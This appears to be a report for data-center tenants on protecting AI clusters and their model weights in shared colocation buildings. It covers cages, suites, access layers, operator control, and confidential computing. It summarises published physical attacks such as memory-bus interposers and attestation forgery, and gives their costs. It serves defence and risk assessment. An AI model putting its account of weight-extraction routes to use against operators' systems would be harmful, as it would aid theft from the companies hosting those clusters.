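# Separating tenants in colocation data centers: cages, suites, shared spaces and AI clusters

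## How a colocation building is divided and who controls each part

Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in someone else's data center for equipment the customer controls. The company that runs the building is the operator, and its customers are the tenants. Equinix and Digital Realty are two of the largest operators. According to Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company has more than 240 data centers, which it calls International Business Exchanges (IBXs), in 71 metropolitan areas. Each tenant gets its own locked space, called an enclosure, which may be as small as one rack or as large as a hall. Tenants share the lobbies, corridors, loading docks, storage areas and, in most cases, the plant that supplies power and cooling.

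Companies share data centers largely because it is cheaper. CoreSite's *Private Data Center Suites*, a sales page from another American operator, likens a rented suite to an in-house data center at lower cost, since the tenants split the overhead. DrPeering's *Security* points out that a large building also spreads the cost of protection over more racks, and that customers often demand more security from a shared building than they would pay for alone. However, shared buildings generally need more complex security systems, so some of the saving is spent on managing the tenants.

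Tenants also choose colocation for its connections. The operator can link a tenant to a network carrier or another tenant with a cross-connect, a cable that never leaves the premises. Many of these links run through a meet-me room, where carriers and tenants physically connect to each other. Some tenants have little choice, though. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe a market in which vacancies have stayed near zero for three years and companies take whatever space they can get.

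### How much computing sits in colocation

Shah and Feldman say colocation makes up more than 90 percent of the world's "public data centers" and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. They give no source for either number and do not define "public data center." The capacity figure agrees with *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, by the market research firm Synergy Research Group. For the end of 2025, Synergy assigns 48 percent of data center capacity to hyperscale companies (the largest cloud and internet firms), 32 percent to companies' own premises and 20 percent to colocation that hyperscale companies do not use. Synergy's data has no counterpart to the 90 percent figure, so only Shah and Feldman's statement supports it.

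The 20 percent figure leaves out a good deal of rented space. Hyperscale companies own the buildings that hold almost 60 percent of their capacity and lease the rest, but Synergy counts the leased part as hyperscale. Since hyperscale companies account for 48 percent of world capacity, the part they lease is about another fifth of the world total. About two fifths of all capacity is therefore in buildings not owned by the companies using it. It is unclear how much of that is in buildings shared with other tenants, because a hyperscale company may lease a whole building.

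Synergy expects hyperscale companies to hold 67 percent of capacity by 2031 and on-premise sites 19 percent, which leaves 14 percent for other colocation. Colocation's share is shrinking, but total capacity is growing so much that Synergy still forecasts colocation capacity growing at close to ten percent a year. Neither source separates AI clusters from other computing.

### What an AI cluster adds

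An AI cluster is a group of servers, most of them packed with graphics processors or similar chips, on a network fast enough for all of them to train or run one model together. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights are stored on drives like any other data, and the servers load them into the processors' memory to run the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without paying for the research and training behind it. Unlike stealing a server, copying the weights removes nothing and leaves the cluster running, so the owner may not learn of the theft for a long time, if ever.

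Shah and Feldman argue that a shared building makes such theft easier, because a neighbor or a maintenance contractor with regular access could leave a surveillance device nearby or swap a component for an altered one. They cite no case of anyone stealing weights this way, but the opportunities are growing as operators seek AI customers. NVIDIA's *DGX-Ready Colocation Data Centers* lists operators that can house its DGX systems, with air or liquid cooling, and Equinix's *Large Footprint Colocation* offers entire suites and data halls for "AI-ready" equipment.

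### The enclosures, from smallest to largest

A cabinet is a single lockable rack. Equinix's *Secure Cabinet* has locking steel doors front and rear and its own panel for fiber connections. A tenant can rent from one cabinet to more than ten. The standard model in Equinix's *Cages and Cabinets* is 600 mm wide and 1200 mm deep, with at least 5 kVA of power (a kilovolt-ampere is roughly a kilowatt). A cabinet may stand in a row with other tenants' racks.

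A cage is an area of a data hall fenced with metal mesh and entered through a locked door. Most cages described in Equinix's *Private Cages* have steel mesh with a two-inch grid, though some have hard walls. Each cabinet position takes up about 20 square feet. The smallest cage in Digital Realty's *Global Colocation Portfolio*, a 2019 brochure, is 100 square feet, which would hold about five cabinets at Equinix's ratio. Equinix's contracts also cap the power for each cage. In the company's example, a ten-cabinet cage capped at 45 kVA averages 4.5 kVA per cabinet.

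A cage may hold more than one tenant. Digital Realty's *Cages* advertises both "shared area and private cages", and Equinix's *Platform Security* mentions shared cages and spaces that resellers fill with their own customers. Anyone assessing a cluster that is already in a cage should find out whether the cage is shared.

A private suite is a room with solid walls inside a shared building, used by one tenant. Stream Data Centers' *Data Center Suites* defines the product by its hard walls and exclusive use, while Digital Realty's *Private Room* also includes dedicated power distribution, cooling, fire systems and security. Not all suites come with separate machinery, and product names overlap. An Equinix cage with four hard walls is close to what Stream sells as a suite, so the floor plan and equipment list are better guides than the product name.

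A data hall is a large room that holds racks. One tenant may take the whole hall, or the operator may divide it into cages and rows of cabinets. A tenant with a whole hall still shares the corridor and loading dock with other tenants.

A single-tenant building has one customer, who may own or lease it. Security Today's *Today's Enterprise* (2024) describes a typical single-organization data center as a hardened shell around large open spaces with rows of cabinets, without the compartments of a colocation building. A customer that takes a whole building has no neighbors, so it may not need the inner fences that separate tenants in a shared one.

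### From the street to the rack

Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023* (2023) lists five layers a visitor must pass to reach a tenant's equipment: the front door, the security desk, a mantrap, the door to the colocation floor, and the gate of the cage or cabinet. Each layer admits a different set of people.

The front door leads from the street into a security lobby. Equinix advertises perimeter fencing with detection devices, though the outer construction differs from site to site. Every tenant's staff use this lobby, as do their suppliers and contractors, who often carry equipment in or out by hand. Guards may search bags where the law allows it. Shipped equipment instead goes through a receiving department away from the colocation area.

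Every visitor checks in at the desk and shows a security officer a government-issued identity document. The officer checks the visitor's identity, but the tenants mostly decide who may enter. Each tenant appoints an administrator who grants access through Equinix's customer portal. According to Equinix, the administrator can let a person move about the building unescorted and can also let that person bring in unregistered guests without booking a visit. The guests must show identification, but no one outside the tenant's company has to vouch for them. Equinix's contract for US state and local governments also counts anyone who accompanies a listed person as an authorized person.

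The mantrap comes next. It is a small vestibule with two interlocked doors. *The Five Rings* (Castaneda, 2020) explains that one door must close before the other opens, so people enter one at a time. Equinix requires both its own staff and visitors to provide at least two proofs of identity to enter the building, such as a card and a biometric reading. The mantrap is meant to catch intruders who follow an authorized person inside, but a neighboring tenant's engineer is allowed through.

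The fourth door opens onto the colocation area, which holds the cages and cabinets. Here a tenant may meet the other tenants on that floor, their contractors and the operator's technicians. Equinix does not disclose where any customer's cage is, forbids visitors to take photographs and requires approval for signs on cages. Its guards also follow visitors' movements to check that they enter only approved areas, according to Lane (2025) in *3 Ways High-Performance Data Centers Mitigate Risk*. Some rooms have stricter rules. EdgeConneX, another operator, admits visitors to its meet-me rooms only with an escort it arranges.

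The last barrier is the tenant's own gate or cabinet door, which both the tenant's people and the operator can open. Equinix installs the cabinets and power circuits, and its technicians enter to do remote hands work (which Equinix calls Smart Hands), meaning tasks the tenant has requested on its equipment. Other tenants can walk up to the mesh of a cage or, in a shared row, to the cabinet itself.

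So only an outsider has to get through all five layers. A neighboring tenant's technician is authorized to pass the first four, which leaves one lock between that technician and the cluster.

Digital Realty's *Northern Virginia IAD38* describes a two-story building in Ashburn that rents out anything from single cabinets to private suites. Its list of security measures starts at the perimeter, with fencing, staffed guard gates, earth banks and gates built to resist vehicles and climbers. Inside, it lists round-the-clock guards, badges with biometrics or photographs, and camera footage that the company keeps for 90 days, whereas Equinix leaves the retention period to each site. The page does not give the order of the inner doors or mention a mantrap, but this may reflect what Digital Realty chose to publish more than how it built the building, so a prospective tenant would have to ask.

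The locks on tenants' cages and cabinets also vary by provider. Equinix fits private cages with a card reader or biometric scanner, while CoreSite uses key locks on cages and cabinets unless the tenant pays for readers.

### Who controls what

A colocation tenant usually has fewer rights than an office tenant. Under Equinix's government contract, the customer gets a license to use the space, but no lease or other property interest, and Equinix decides exactly where in the building that space will be. The table shows who controls what at Equinix. The rules on doors and cameras come from Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*.

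| Part | What the operator controls | What the tenant controls |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | The building, the shared spaces and the construction of cages | The choice of enclosure and, at some sites, of mesh or hard walls |
| Door system | All building doors and, by default, the enclosure's lock; Equinix keeps a right of emergency entry | The list of people admitted; in a private cage, its own door system if Equinix approves |
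| Cameras | Entrances, shared aisles and one camera facing the cage door from inside | Its own cameras, with approval, showing only its own space |
| Guards | Hiring, training and patrols | Nothing by default; Castaneda notes that some tenants post a hired guard at the cage |
| Power | Supply, backup and the circuits into each cabinet | One circuit or a redundant pair, and consumption below the agreed ceiling |
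| Cooling | The plant and the air, which Equinix undertakes to keep between 18 and 27°C | Heat output within each cabinet's rating |
| Cabling | Cross-connects and their routes through the building | Cables between its own machines, and the traffic on every line |
| Servers | Nothing, apart from work the tenant requests | Purchase, configuration, repair and monitoring |
| Software | Nothing | Everything, including encryption and keys |

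The operator secures the building, leaving tenants to secure their own machines. Equinix makes its colocation customers responsible for most of the computing stack, and CoreSite's *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT* describes customers as accountable for their racks and everything in them, from the hardware to the data.

Control is less clearly divided at the doors and the cables. A tenant decides who may enter its cage, but by default the operator's portal stores the access list and the operator's locks enforce it, so the tenant depends on the operator's systems and staff. The operator lays cross-connect cables through parts of the building that it controls, but Equinix states that it monitors neither cross-connects nor customers' equipment, and leaves that monitoring to the tenant.

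A failure by the operator also quickly becomes the tenant's problem. Lane, writing on Equinix's blog, advises customers to treat hardware that an unauthorized person has accessed as breached, "along with the entire environment in which it was deployed".

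## Deciding what must be protected if someone reaches the hardware

Locks and guards sometimes fail, and some people who reach a rack are authorized to be there. Before choosing an enclosure, a tenant should therefore work out what someone standing at its servers could gain, which depends on what the cluster does. If it runs a freely downloadable model, it has no secret weights to lose, but its chips are still worth stealing and its users' data may be private. A cluster training a company's next model also has secret weights to protect.

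### Who might reach the rack and what they could take

An outsider who gets in probably has only minutes before someone questions them. A neighboring tenant's technician can spend hours in the same hall and return every week, but has no reason to be inside the enclosure. A contractor or one of the operator's remote hands technicians may have the server open on a bench, with a work order to explain it. The tenant's own staff have the most access.

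The research institute RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources: amateurs, opportunistic professionals, crime syndicates and insiders, leading state agencies on routine operations, and the most capable of those agencies on top-priority operations. In a shared building, access matters as much as resources, because an amateur who works for a maintenance contractor can do things at a rack that a skilled gang abroad cannot.

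The table lists what each of these people could gain. The times for fitting a device come from published research, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Gain | Time at the rack | Would the tenant notice? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or servers to resell | Minutes per server | Yes, when the machine goes offline | Locks, cameras and an inventory |
| A drive | A minute or two | Yes if it was in use; perhaps not if it was a spare or awaiting disposal | Disk encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere |
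| Weights in memory | Minutes to fit a device, then time to collect data | Perhaps only as an unexplained restart | Confidential computing, within limits, and tamper detection |
| A planted device or altered part | Minutes | Possibly never | Secure boot against altered firmware; inspection and tamper detection against added hardware |
| An outage | Seconds | Immediately | Spare capacity and backups |

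Theft for resale is the simplest case. Disk encryption does not prevent it, but it makes the loss of a server or drive purely financial, provided that the key is not on the same machine. It does not protect data while the server is running, because the drive is already unlocked.

With secure boot, each piece of startup software checks the digital signature of the next before running it, so altered firmware should fail the check. A device that only reads signals on the wiring changes no software, so secure boot will not detect it. Most servers also contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets technicians control the whole machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call the effects of misusing it potentially "catastrophic". In confidential mode, Blackwell and Hopper GPUs block this controller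 from tenant data and switch off the hardware debugging port.

Weights in memory are the hardest to protect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that an ordinary server leaves them unencrypted in its main memory and on the connections between chips, where someone with physical access can read them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how a GPU stores a model, describes two earlier attacks. One recovers a model's structure and weights with high accuracy from the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The other copies the contents of GPU memory without disturbing the workload.

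### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and prove to a remote party what software is running. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program.

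The sequence below combines the description of AMD's design in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) with the steps for GPUs and for releasing weights in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

1. The server starts under secure boot. The GPU checks its own firmware and runs only what NVIDIA has signed.
2. A small security processor inside the main processor creates a random key for the virtual machine. The key never leaves the chip in readable form.
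3. The memory controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, but it sees only scrambled data, and the hardware catches its attempts to swap or replay that data.
4. The security processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with.
5. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a session key and encrypt the traffic between them. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt their links to each other, which the older Hopper generation leaves unencrypted in eight-GPU servers.
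6. The weights are still encrypted at this point. The virtual machine asks an outside key service for the key, and sends signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The signatures trace back to secrets that the manufacturers built into the chips.
7. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

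Steps 6 and 7 are called remote attestation. They make a server carried out of the building of little use to someone who wants the weights, because its drives hold only encrypted data and the key service can withhold the decryption keys. The GPU also destroys its session keys when it resets. Asad and colleagues therefore conclude that a customer does not have to trust a technician who handles a switched-off server.

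Attestation identifies the software, but the fingerprint will still match if the approved software has a flaw or a hidden back door. NVIDIA adds that applications must secure their own network connections and storage. No vendor promises protection against outages, since encryption cannot stop someone from cutting the power.

How much the protection slows a server depends on the work. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With it on, running a model was about 1 to 3 percent slower and training was 10 to 13 percent slower, because training sends more encrypted traffic between GPUs. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent of its performance. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance on the newer B300, though its measurements show throughput falling by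 1 to 7.5 percent.

Both tests used a single server, but a large training run uses many. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protection to a full rack of its Vera Rubin systems. A tenant whose cluster spans several racks should therefore measure how much the protection slows its own workload before relying on it.

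Neither test examined whether the protection holds, and outsiders can only partly check NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from scattered documents. Only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source, and the paper includes informed guesses about parts the researchers could not test.

### Where the protection stops

AMD and Intel built these features for cloud computing, to protect a customer's virtual machine from the software of the company whose server it runs on. A colocation tenant usually owns the server and runs the hypervisor itself, so protection from the hypervisor helps mainly against the tenant's own administrators or an intruder who has taken over their accounts. Someone who can open the server is a greater threat, and the vendors promise much less protection against physical attacks. Asad and colleagues state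 that AMD's design assumes that whoever physically hosts a running machine will not attack its chips or memory connections.

Researchers showed in 2025 that such attacks had become cheap, using a small device on the server's memory connection. The Belgian university KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, puts the cost of that attack's device below 50 euros and says that limited access to the motherboard is enough. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives about $1,000 for WireTap. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a similar attack works on current servers with DDR5 memory for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

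Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD replied to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

| Result | Products affected | Reported cost | Vendor reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Both call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
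| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 processors; DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's position is unchanged; AMD plans no fix |

TEE.fail matters to an AI cluster mainly because it defeats attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a secret key used to attest Intel machines from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection. A key service that accepted such a false attestation would send the attacker the key to the weights. According to the researchers, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix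 the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

SecurityWeek reports that Intel pointed Battering RAM's potential victims to another form of memory encryption on some Xeon processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. AMD considers attacks that require physical access out of scope, but in December 2025 it began releasing fixes for a flaw that requires such access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

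Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a different limit for NVIDIA, which defends against "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones. Their white paper also sets the goal that devices on the processor's memory connection must not leak data or code. But it leaves encrypting that memory to the processor makers, who exclude this kind of attack. A tenant therefore cannot rely on NVIDIA's goal for the part of the server that Intel or AMD supplies.

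Two results from September 2026 made matters worse. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a small, low-cost device for DDR5 servers that someone can install in minutes. It interferes with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and on Intel TDX it also allows forged attestation. The device runs at full speed, unlike earlier DDR5 devices, which were bulky and slowed the memory down, giving the tenant a chance to notice. *Mior* (2026) broke AMD SEV-SNP with software alone, allowing a malicious hypervisor to read protected memory or forge attestation reports.

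### What the split between operator and tenant changes

Both DDR5 attacks require more than the device. TEE.fail takes about three minutes but also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). DDRop also requires control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

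In a public cloud, one company may control both the building and the hypervisor. In colocation, the operator controls the building and the tenant controls the software, so an operator's technician would need a stolen account or help from one of the tenant's administrators to get both kinds of access. A tenant can preserve this separation by never giving remote hands staff an administrator's password and by keeping the management controllers on a network that only its own people can reach. The separation doesn't protect customers who rent servers from the tenant but distrust it, because the tenant controls the software and can also open the machines.

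The split does not help a tenant that leaves confidential computing off. *CloakLM* describes attacks in which someone with access to the hardware exploits unprotected connections and GPU memory. Turning confidential computing on therefore still makes theft harder, even though it does not make a server safe from someone with that access.

Attestation also does not reveal where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a verified server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

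In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second signature, from a security chip that the data center's owner has certified, to show the machine is in a known building. They assume the owner will not attack its own customers because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain. They built a prototype on Google's cloud, where Google owns the servers. A colocation operator does not own its tenants' machines and would have to start certifying them. Even then, a tenant would have to trust the company whose staff it may be worried about.

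A tenant that buys its own servers has a simpler option. It can record the identity of each processor before installation and configure its key service to refuse all others, a restriction that Chuang and colleagues also suggest. This blocks reports forged with a key from someone else's processor. It does not help if the attacker has tampered with one of the tenant's own servers, so its protection depends on keeping those servers physically secure.

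### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic faced a public argument over how far physical access to hardware undermines a promise to protect model weights. The argument was about data centers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their own cloud services, and colocation did not come up.

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. The version then in force promised strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that Anthropic's weights run in many ordinary data centers belonging to the three cloud companies, and that a senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team nearly unlimited access to the machines, if necessary by having access logs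 altered. With that access, he argued, a competent team could extract the weights. He thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk in the following year at about 6 percent.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same level of protection everywhere its models run, including cloud data centers, and that it had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the policy excluded the scenario. A May 2025 update to the policy had ruled out "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

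Habryka objected that few readers would take "insider" to include another company's employees. Karnofsky replied that he had understood it to mean people authorized to access the weights, wherever they work. Habryka answered that a data center executive without that authorization is not an insider under this definition, so the promise still covers an attack by such an executive. Karnofsky did not accept that Anthropic was in breach, but said he would push for clearer wording. The exchange did not settle whether the protections would stop such a team, because Anthropic had published too little about them for an outsider to judge.

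Another participant defended the cloud companies by pointing to Amazon's Nitro System, the custom hardware and software on which Amazon runs its customers' virtual machines. Amazon designed it so that no employee can read customer data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. Physical access to a server is therefore different from being able to log in to it. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. The 2025 and 2026 results support that reply for Intel and AMD servers, but none of them tested Nitro. NCC Group's finding covers what employees can do through the system, not what someone could do by modifying the hardware.

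Much of Habryka's argument about access also applies to colocation. Since the operator runs the doors and most of the cameras, a dishonest manager could let someone in and alter the records of the visit. A shared building also admits other tenants and their contractors, whom a cloud company would not allow into its own site. Habryka's suggestion that insiders might redirect work to a different machine applies less well, because a colocation operator does not assign the tenant's software to servers.

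The three cloud companies also develop AI models or invest heavily in them, so they might profit from a rival's weights. A colocation operator generally has no use for the weights, which makes a theft ordered by its management less plausible. A technician could still take a bribe, and a government could pressure the operator.

A colocation tenant cannot rely on the Nitro defense unless it brings comparable hardware. Amazon designs the servers, writes the software beneath the virtual machines and runs the building. A colocation tenant with standard servers has to set up its own secure boot, confidential computing and controls on administrators, in a room to which someone else still has a key.

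A tenant with a security policy can avoid the argument over wording by stating which group the operator's employees belong to. A remote hands technician who may work on a server could count as a sophisticated insider under the written definition in Anthropic's policy, in which case the promise would not apply. The same technician would be an ordinary attacker under Karnofsky's reading, and the promise would apply.

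### Tamper-proof cages

If encryption cannot protect a running server from someone who opens it, the server could destroy its secrets when opened. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for colocation and names Equinix and Digital Realty as possible hosts. The goal is to let companies that distrust each other compute on their combined data from servers in the same building, even though the operator can physically reach every company's machines.

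They propose a "tamper-proof cage" around the server, which has a different purpose from the mesh cages that divide a data hall. In one version, sensors detect a breach and alert the processor, which immediately erases its registers and memory. In another, the cage cuts the power, and in a third, it physically damages the server. The researchers don't recommend one version over the others and leave the design to future work, so a tenant cannot yet order a cage based on their paper.

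An AI cluster would raise problems that the proposal does not address. A running model's weights are mostly in the GPUs' memory, so erasing the processor's memory is not enough. Cutting the power affects both, and memory encryption protects any data that briefly remains in main memory. But a false alarm could then stop a training run spread across hundreds of servers, and anyone could deliberately cause an outage by setting off a sensor. Technicians would need an authorized way to open the cage for repairs, which an attacker could try to abuse. The operator and neighboring tenants are unlikely to accept a device that destroys servers in a shared hall. A cage would also not protect against a device installed before the cage was closed, or against information leaking through power draw and heat.

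Chip makers are also working on tamper resistance, but not yet for the chips that most need it in an AI cluster. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The article appears to concern Versal, a family of programmable chips, not the EPYC processors AMD sells for servers.

Liu and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, having an employee or hired guard watch the server, which tenants can already do where the operator permits it. A guard cannot see a device inside a closed machine but can prevent a technician from working on the machine alone. The tenant's key service should also withhold the weights after any unexplained restart until someone the tenant trusts has inspected the machine, because fitting a device to a server's memory normally means shutting the server down.

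## Choosing between a cabinet, a cage, a suite and a hall

Encryption cannot fully protect a running server from someone who opens it, so the enclosure has to keep people away from the hardware or at least show that someone got in. The table compares the four kinds of enclosure before any upgrades.

| Enclosure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Signs of entry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | A passerby opening a server | Neighbors can stand at the door and look in; cables enter above and below | A damaged lock or broken seal | Lowest; no extra floor space |
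| Cage | Neighbors walking up to the cabinets | The view through the mesh, and often the space above and below it | Cut wire or loose panels, visible from the aisle | A modest fee; little effect on airflow |
| Suite | Neighbors looking in or reaching through | Ducts, cable openings and any gap above the ceiling or under the floor | Damage to walls, perhaps out of sight | Separate air supply and sprinklers; slow to rebuild |
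| Hall | Other tenants entering the room | Corridor doors, ducts and visits by the operator's technicians | Forced doors; small changes are hard to spot among hundreds of racks | Highest total rent, including any unused space |

### A cabinet in a shared row

The European and Middle Eastern cabinets in Equinix's *Secure Cabinet with kVA-Based Power* are at least 2.2 meters high. Their front and rear doors are perforated, because servers draw in cool air at the front and blow hot air out at the back. The doors stop a passerby from pulling out a drive, but a neighbor's technician can still stand right in front of the tenant's machines and look at them through the holes.

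Equinix's cabinets lock at the front and rear, although MH USA's *Data Center Cage Design*, a guide from an American cage installer, argues that cabinet locks secure only the front. The sides are a more likely weakness. Equinix's *Customer Installation Guidelines* require side panels in shared areas to control airflow, and mention that people have often removed them to run short cables between cabinets. A missing panel between two tenants' cabinets could let one tenant reach the other's equipment without opening the other's cabinet door. Cables enter through brushes or rubber seals, which limit airflow but would not stop a determined person.

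A cluster that needs several cabinets may also be split up. Equinix warns that it may not install all of a tenant's cabinets in the same secure area, and a tenant in shared space may have to order cross-connects to link its own machines. CPNI's *The data hall*, which is British government guidance, advises tenants to ask for their racks to be grouped together and to keep cable runs short.

Forcing a door usually leaves damage, but opening it with the key or code does not. CPNI recommends tamper-evident seals on racks and cables, which can reveal this kind of entry if the intruder cannot replace them. At the New York Stock Exchange's data center in New Jersey, tenants may fit a lockbox (an anti-tamper frame or box) inside the cabinet and close it with a sticker or zip tie. NYSE Technologies Connectivity's *US Liquidity Center Operating Policies & Procedures* (2025) require tenants to keep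 the lockbox key and the stickers or ties in plain view in the same cabinet, so that staff can open the box in an emergency. Anyone who opens the cabinet may therefore find both the key and a fresh seal. Individually numbered seals would make a replacement obvious if the tenant kept the list of numbers elsewhere and checked it.

### A mesh cage

A cage keeps other tenants away from the cabinets. If the cabinets inside also lock, an intruder has to get through two barriers. Equinix also supplies open cabinets for cages, which leave the cage door as the only barrier, but it discourages them for running equipment because they let cool air escape.

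The wire in Equinix's mesh is 0.15 inches thick, but the company's specification does not cover the posts and fixings, which matter as much. Southwest Solutions Group's *Wire Mesh Partitions Specifications* (2021) requires two-inch square steel posts, welded to quarter-inch base plates that bolt to the floor. Chatsworth Products' *Wire Cage Enclosures* describes a cage with all the assembly hardware on the inside, so nobody can loosen a panel from the aisle. An assessor can check this in a minute by walking around the cage and looking for bolts.

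People outside a mesh cage can see everything in it. eStruxture's *Cage*, a glossary entry from a Canadian operator, compares the arrangement to a zoo, where visitors see everything from a safe distance. CoreSite's *Colocation Cage* presents this visibility as a security advantage because it makes activity easier to monitor. It does help guards, but it also lets a neighbor in the next aisle count the racks, recognize the equipment and learn when the tenant's staff are usually there.

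An operator's photography ban only stops people who obey it, and the operator may take pictures itself. When Equinix finds an airflow fault in a cage, it sends the customer photographs of the fault unless the customer has a strict no-photo policy. A tenant that wants to stay anonymous should adopt such a policy and follow CPNI's advice to leave its name off racks and use coded labels.

A two-inch opening is too small for most hands but large enough for fingers or a thin tool, so equipment should sit well back from the mesh or behind a solid cabinet side. Chatsworth's mesh has smaller openings, two inches by one, and MH USA's *Server Cages & Data Center Security Enclosures* lists grids as fine as three quarters of an inch.

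The largest gaps are often above and below a cage's mesh walls. Equinix's *Private Cage with kVA-Based Power* lists a mesh roof and walls that extend below the raised floor as optional accessories, so a standard cage may have neither. A raised floor is made of removable tiles on short supports, with cables or cooling air underneath. If the mesh stops at the tiles, the space underneath is open between one tenant's area and the next.

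### Why operators use mesh

Cages are mesh mainly because tenants in a hall share its air. The cooling plant supplies the whole room, and a solid partition could trap hot air on one side or keep cool air from the other. MH USA describes typical cage mesh as 60 to 80 percent open. The openings also let sprinkler water and fire-suppression gas through. With solid walls, the operator might have to add sprinklers, smoke detectors and air ducts to each tenant's area.

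Mesh is also quick to put up and take down. The panels bolt together, and MH USA's *Wire Mesh Security Cages for Data Centers* says crews can usually install them without stopping work in the rest of the building. The company says most projects take two to three weeks from first contact to finished cage. When a tenant leaves or expands, the operator can move the panels.

These advantages are smaller for an AI cluster. MH USA considers standard two-inch mesh adequate for most racks of up to 10 kW, and recommends larger openings or extra airflow measures above that. Air-cooled AI racks commonly draw several times as much power. Larger openings would be easier to reach through, so a better solution is containment, which closes off the aisles with barriers to keep the cool air in front of the cabinets from mixing with the hot air behind them.

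Equinix now requires containment in every new deployment, including self-closing aisle doors and "blocked-up cage walls". A new cage may therefore have solid sections even if the tenant did not ask for privacy. Liquid cooling makes a cluster less dependent on air moving through the fence, because water carries away most of the heat, but the cluster still needs some airflow. If a tenth of the heat from a 240 kW rack enters the room, that is 24 kW, more than many air-cooled racks produce in total.

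### Upgrading a cage

A mesh ceiling stops people from climbing over the walls. MH USA's design guide calls ceilings mandatory in data centers, but the company's *Data Center Security Cages & Server Room Enclosures* also describes open-top cages as common where staff need access to overhead cables. MH USA sells both, so calling ceilings "mandatory" is not evidence of what operators install. An open top matters much less if the walls nearly touch the building's ceiling than if they end just above the racks. The ceiling panels have to be mesh too, so that sprinklers still work, and the openings for cable trays should be no larger than the cables need.

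The walls should continue below the raised floor to the concrete. This barrier is hard for a tenant to inspect. Equinix, for example, allows only its own employees under the raised floor. A tenant should ask the operator to lift tiles along the whole boundary during handover, and again after any cabling work nearby. A cage that stands directly on concrete has no space underneath to inspect.

Opaque panels, or the hard walls that Equinix offers at some sites, block the view and stop people from reaching through. They also block air and sprinkler spray and hide an intruder from passing guards. A tenant can reduce these problems by covering only the sides that neighbors walk past, up to the height of the racks, and by adding a camera inside. CPNI also suggests grilles on air ducts and cable routes, which are useful in any enclosure.

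For a cluster with secret weights, a cage ceiling and an underfloor barrier should take priority over opaque panels. A neighbor who can climb into the cage may reach the weights, which is worse than learning something about the cluster by seeing the racks.

### A walled suite

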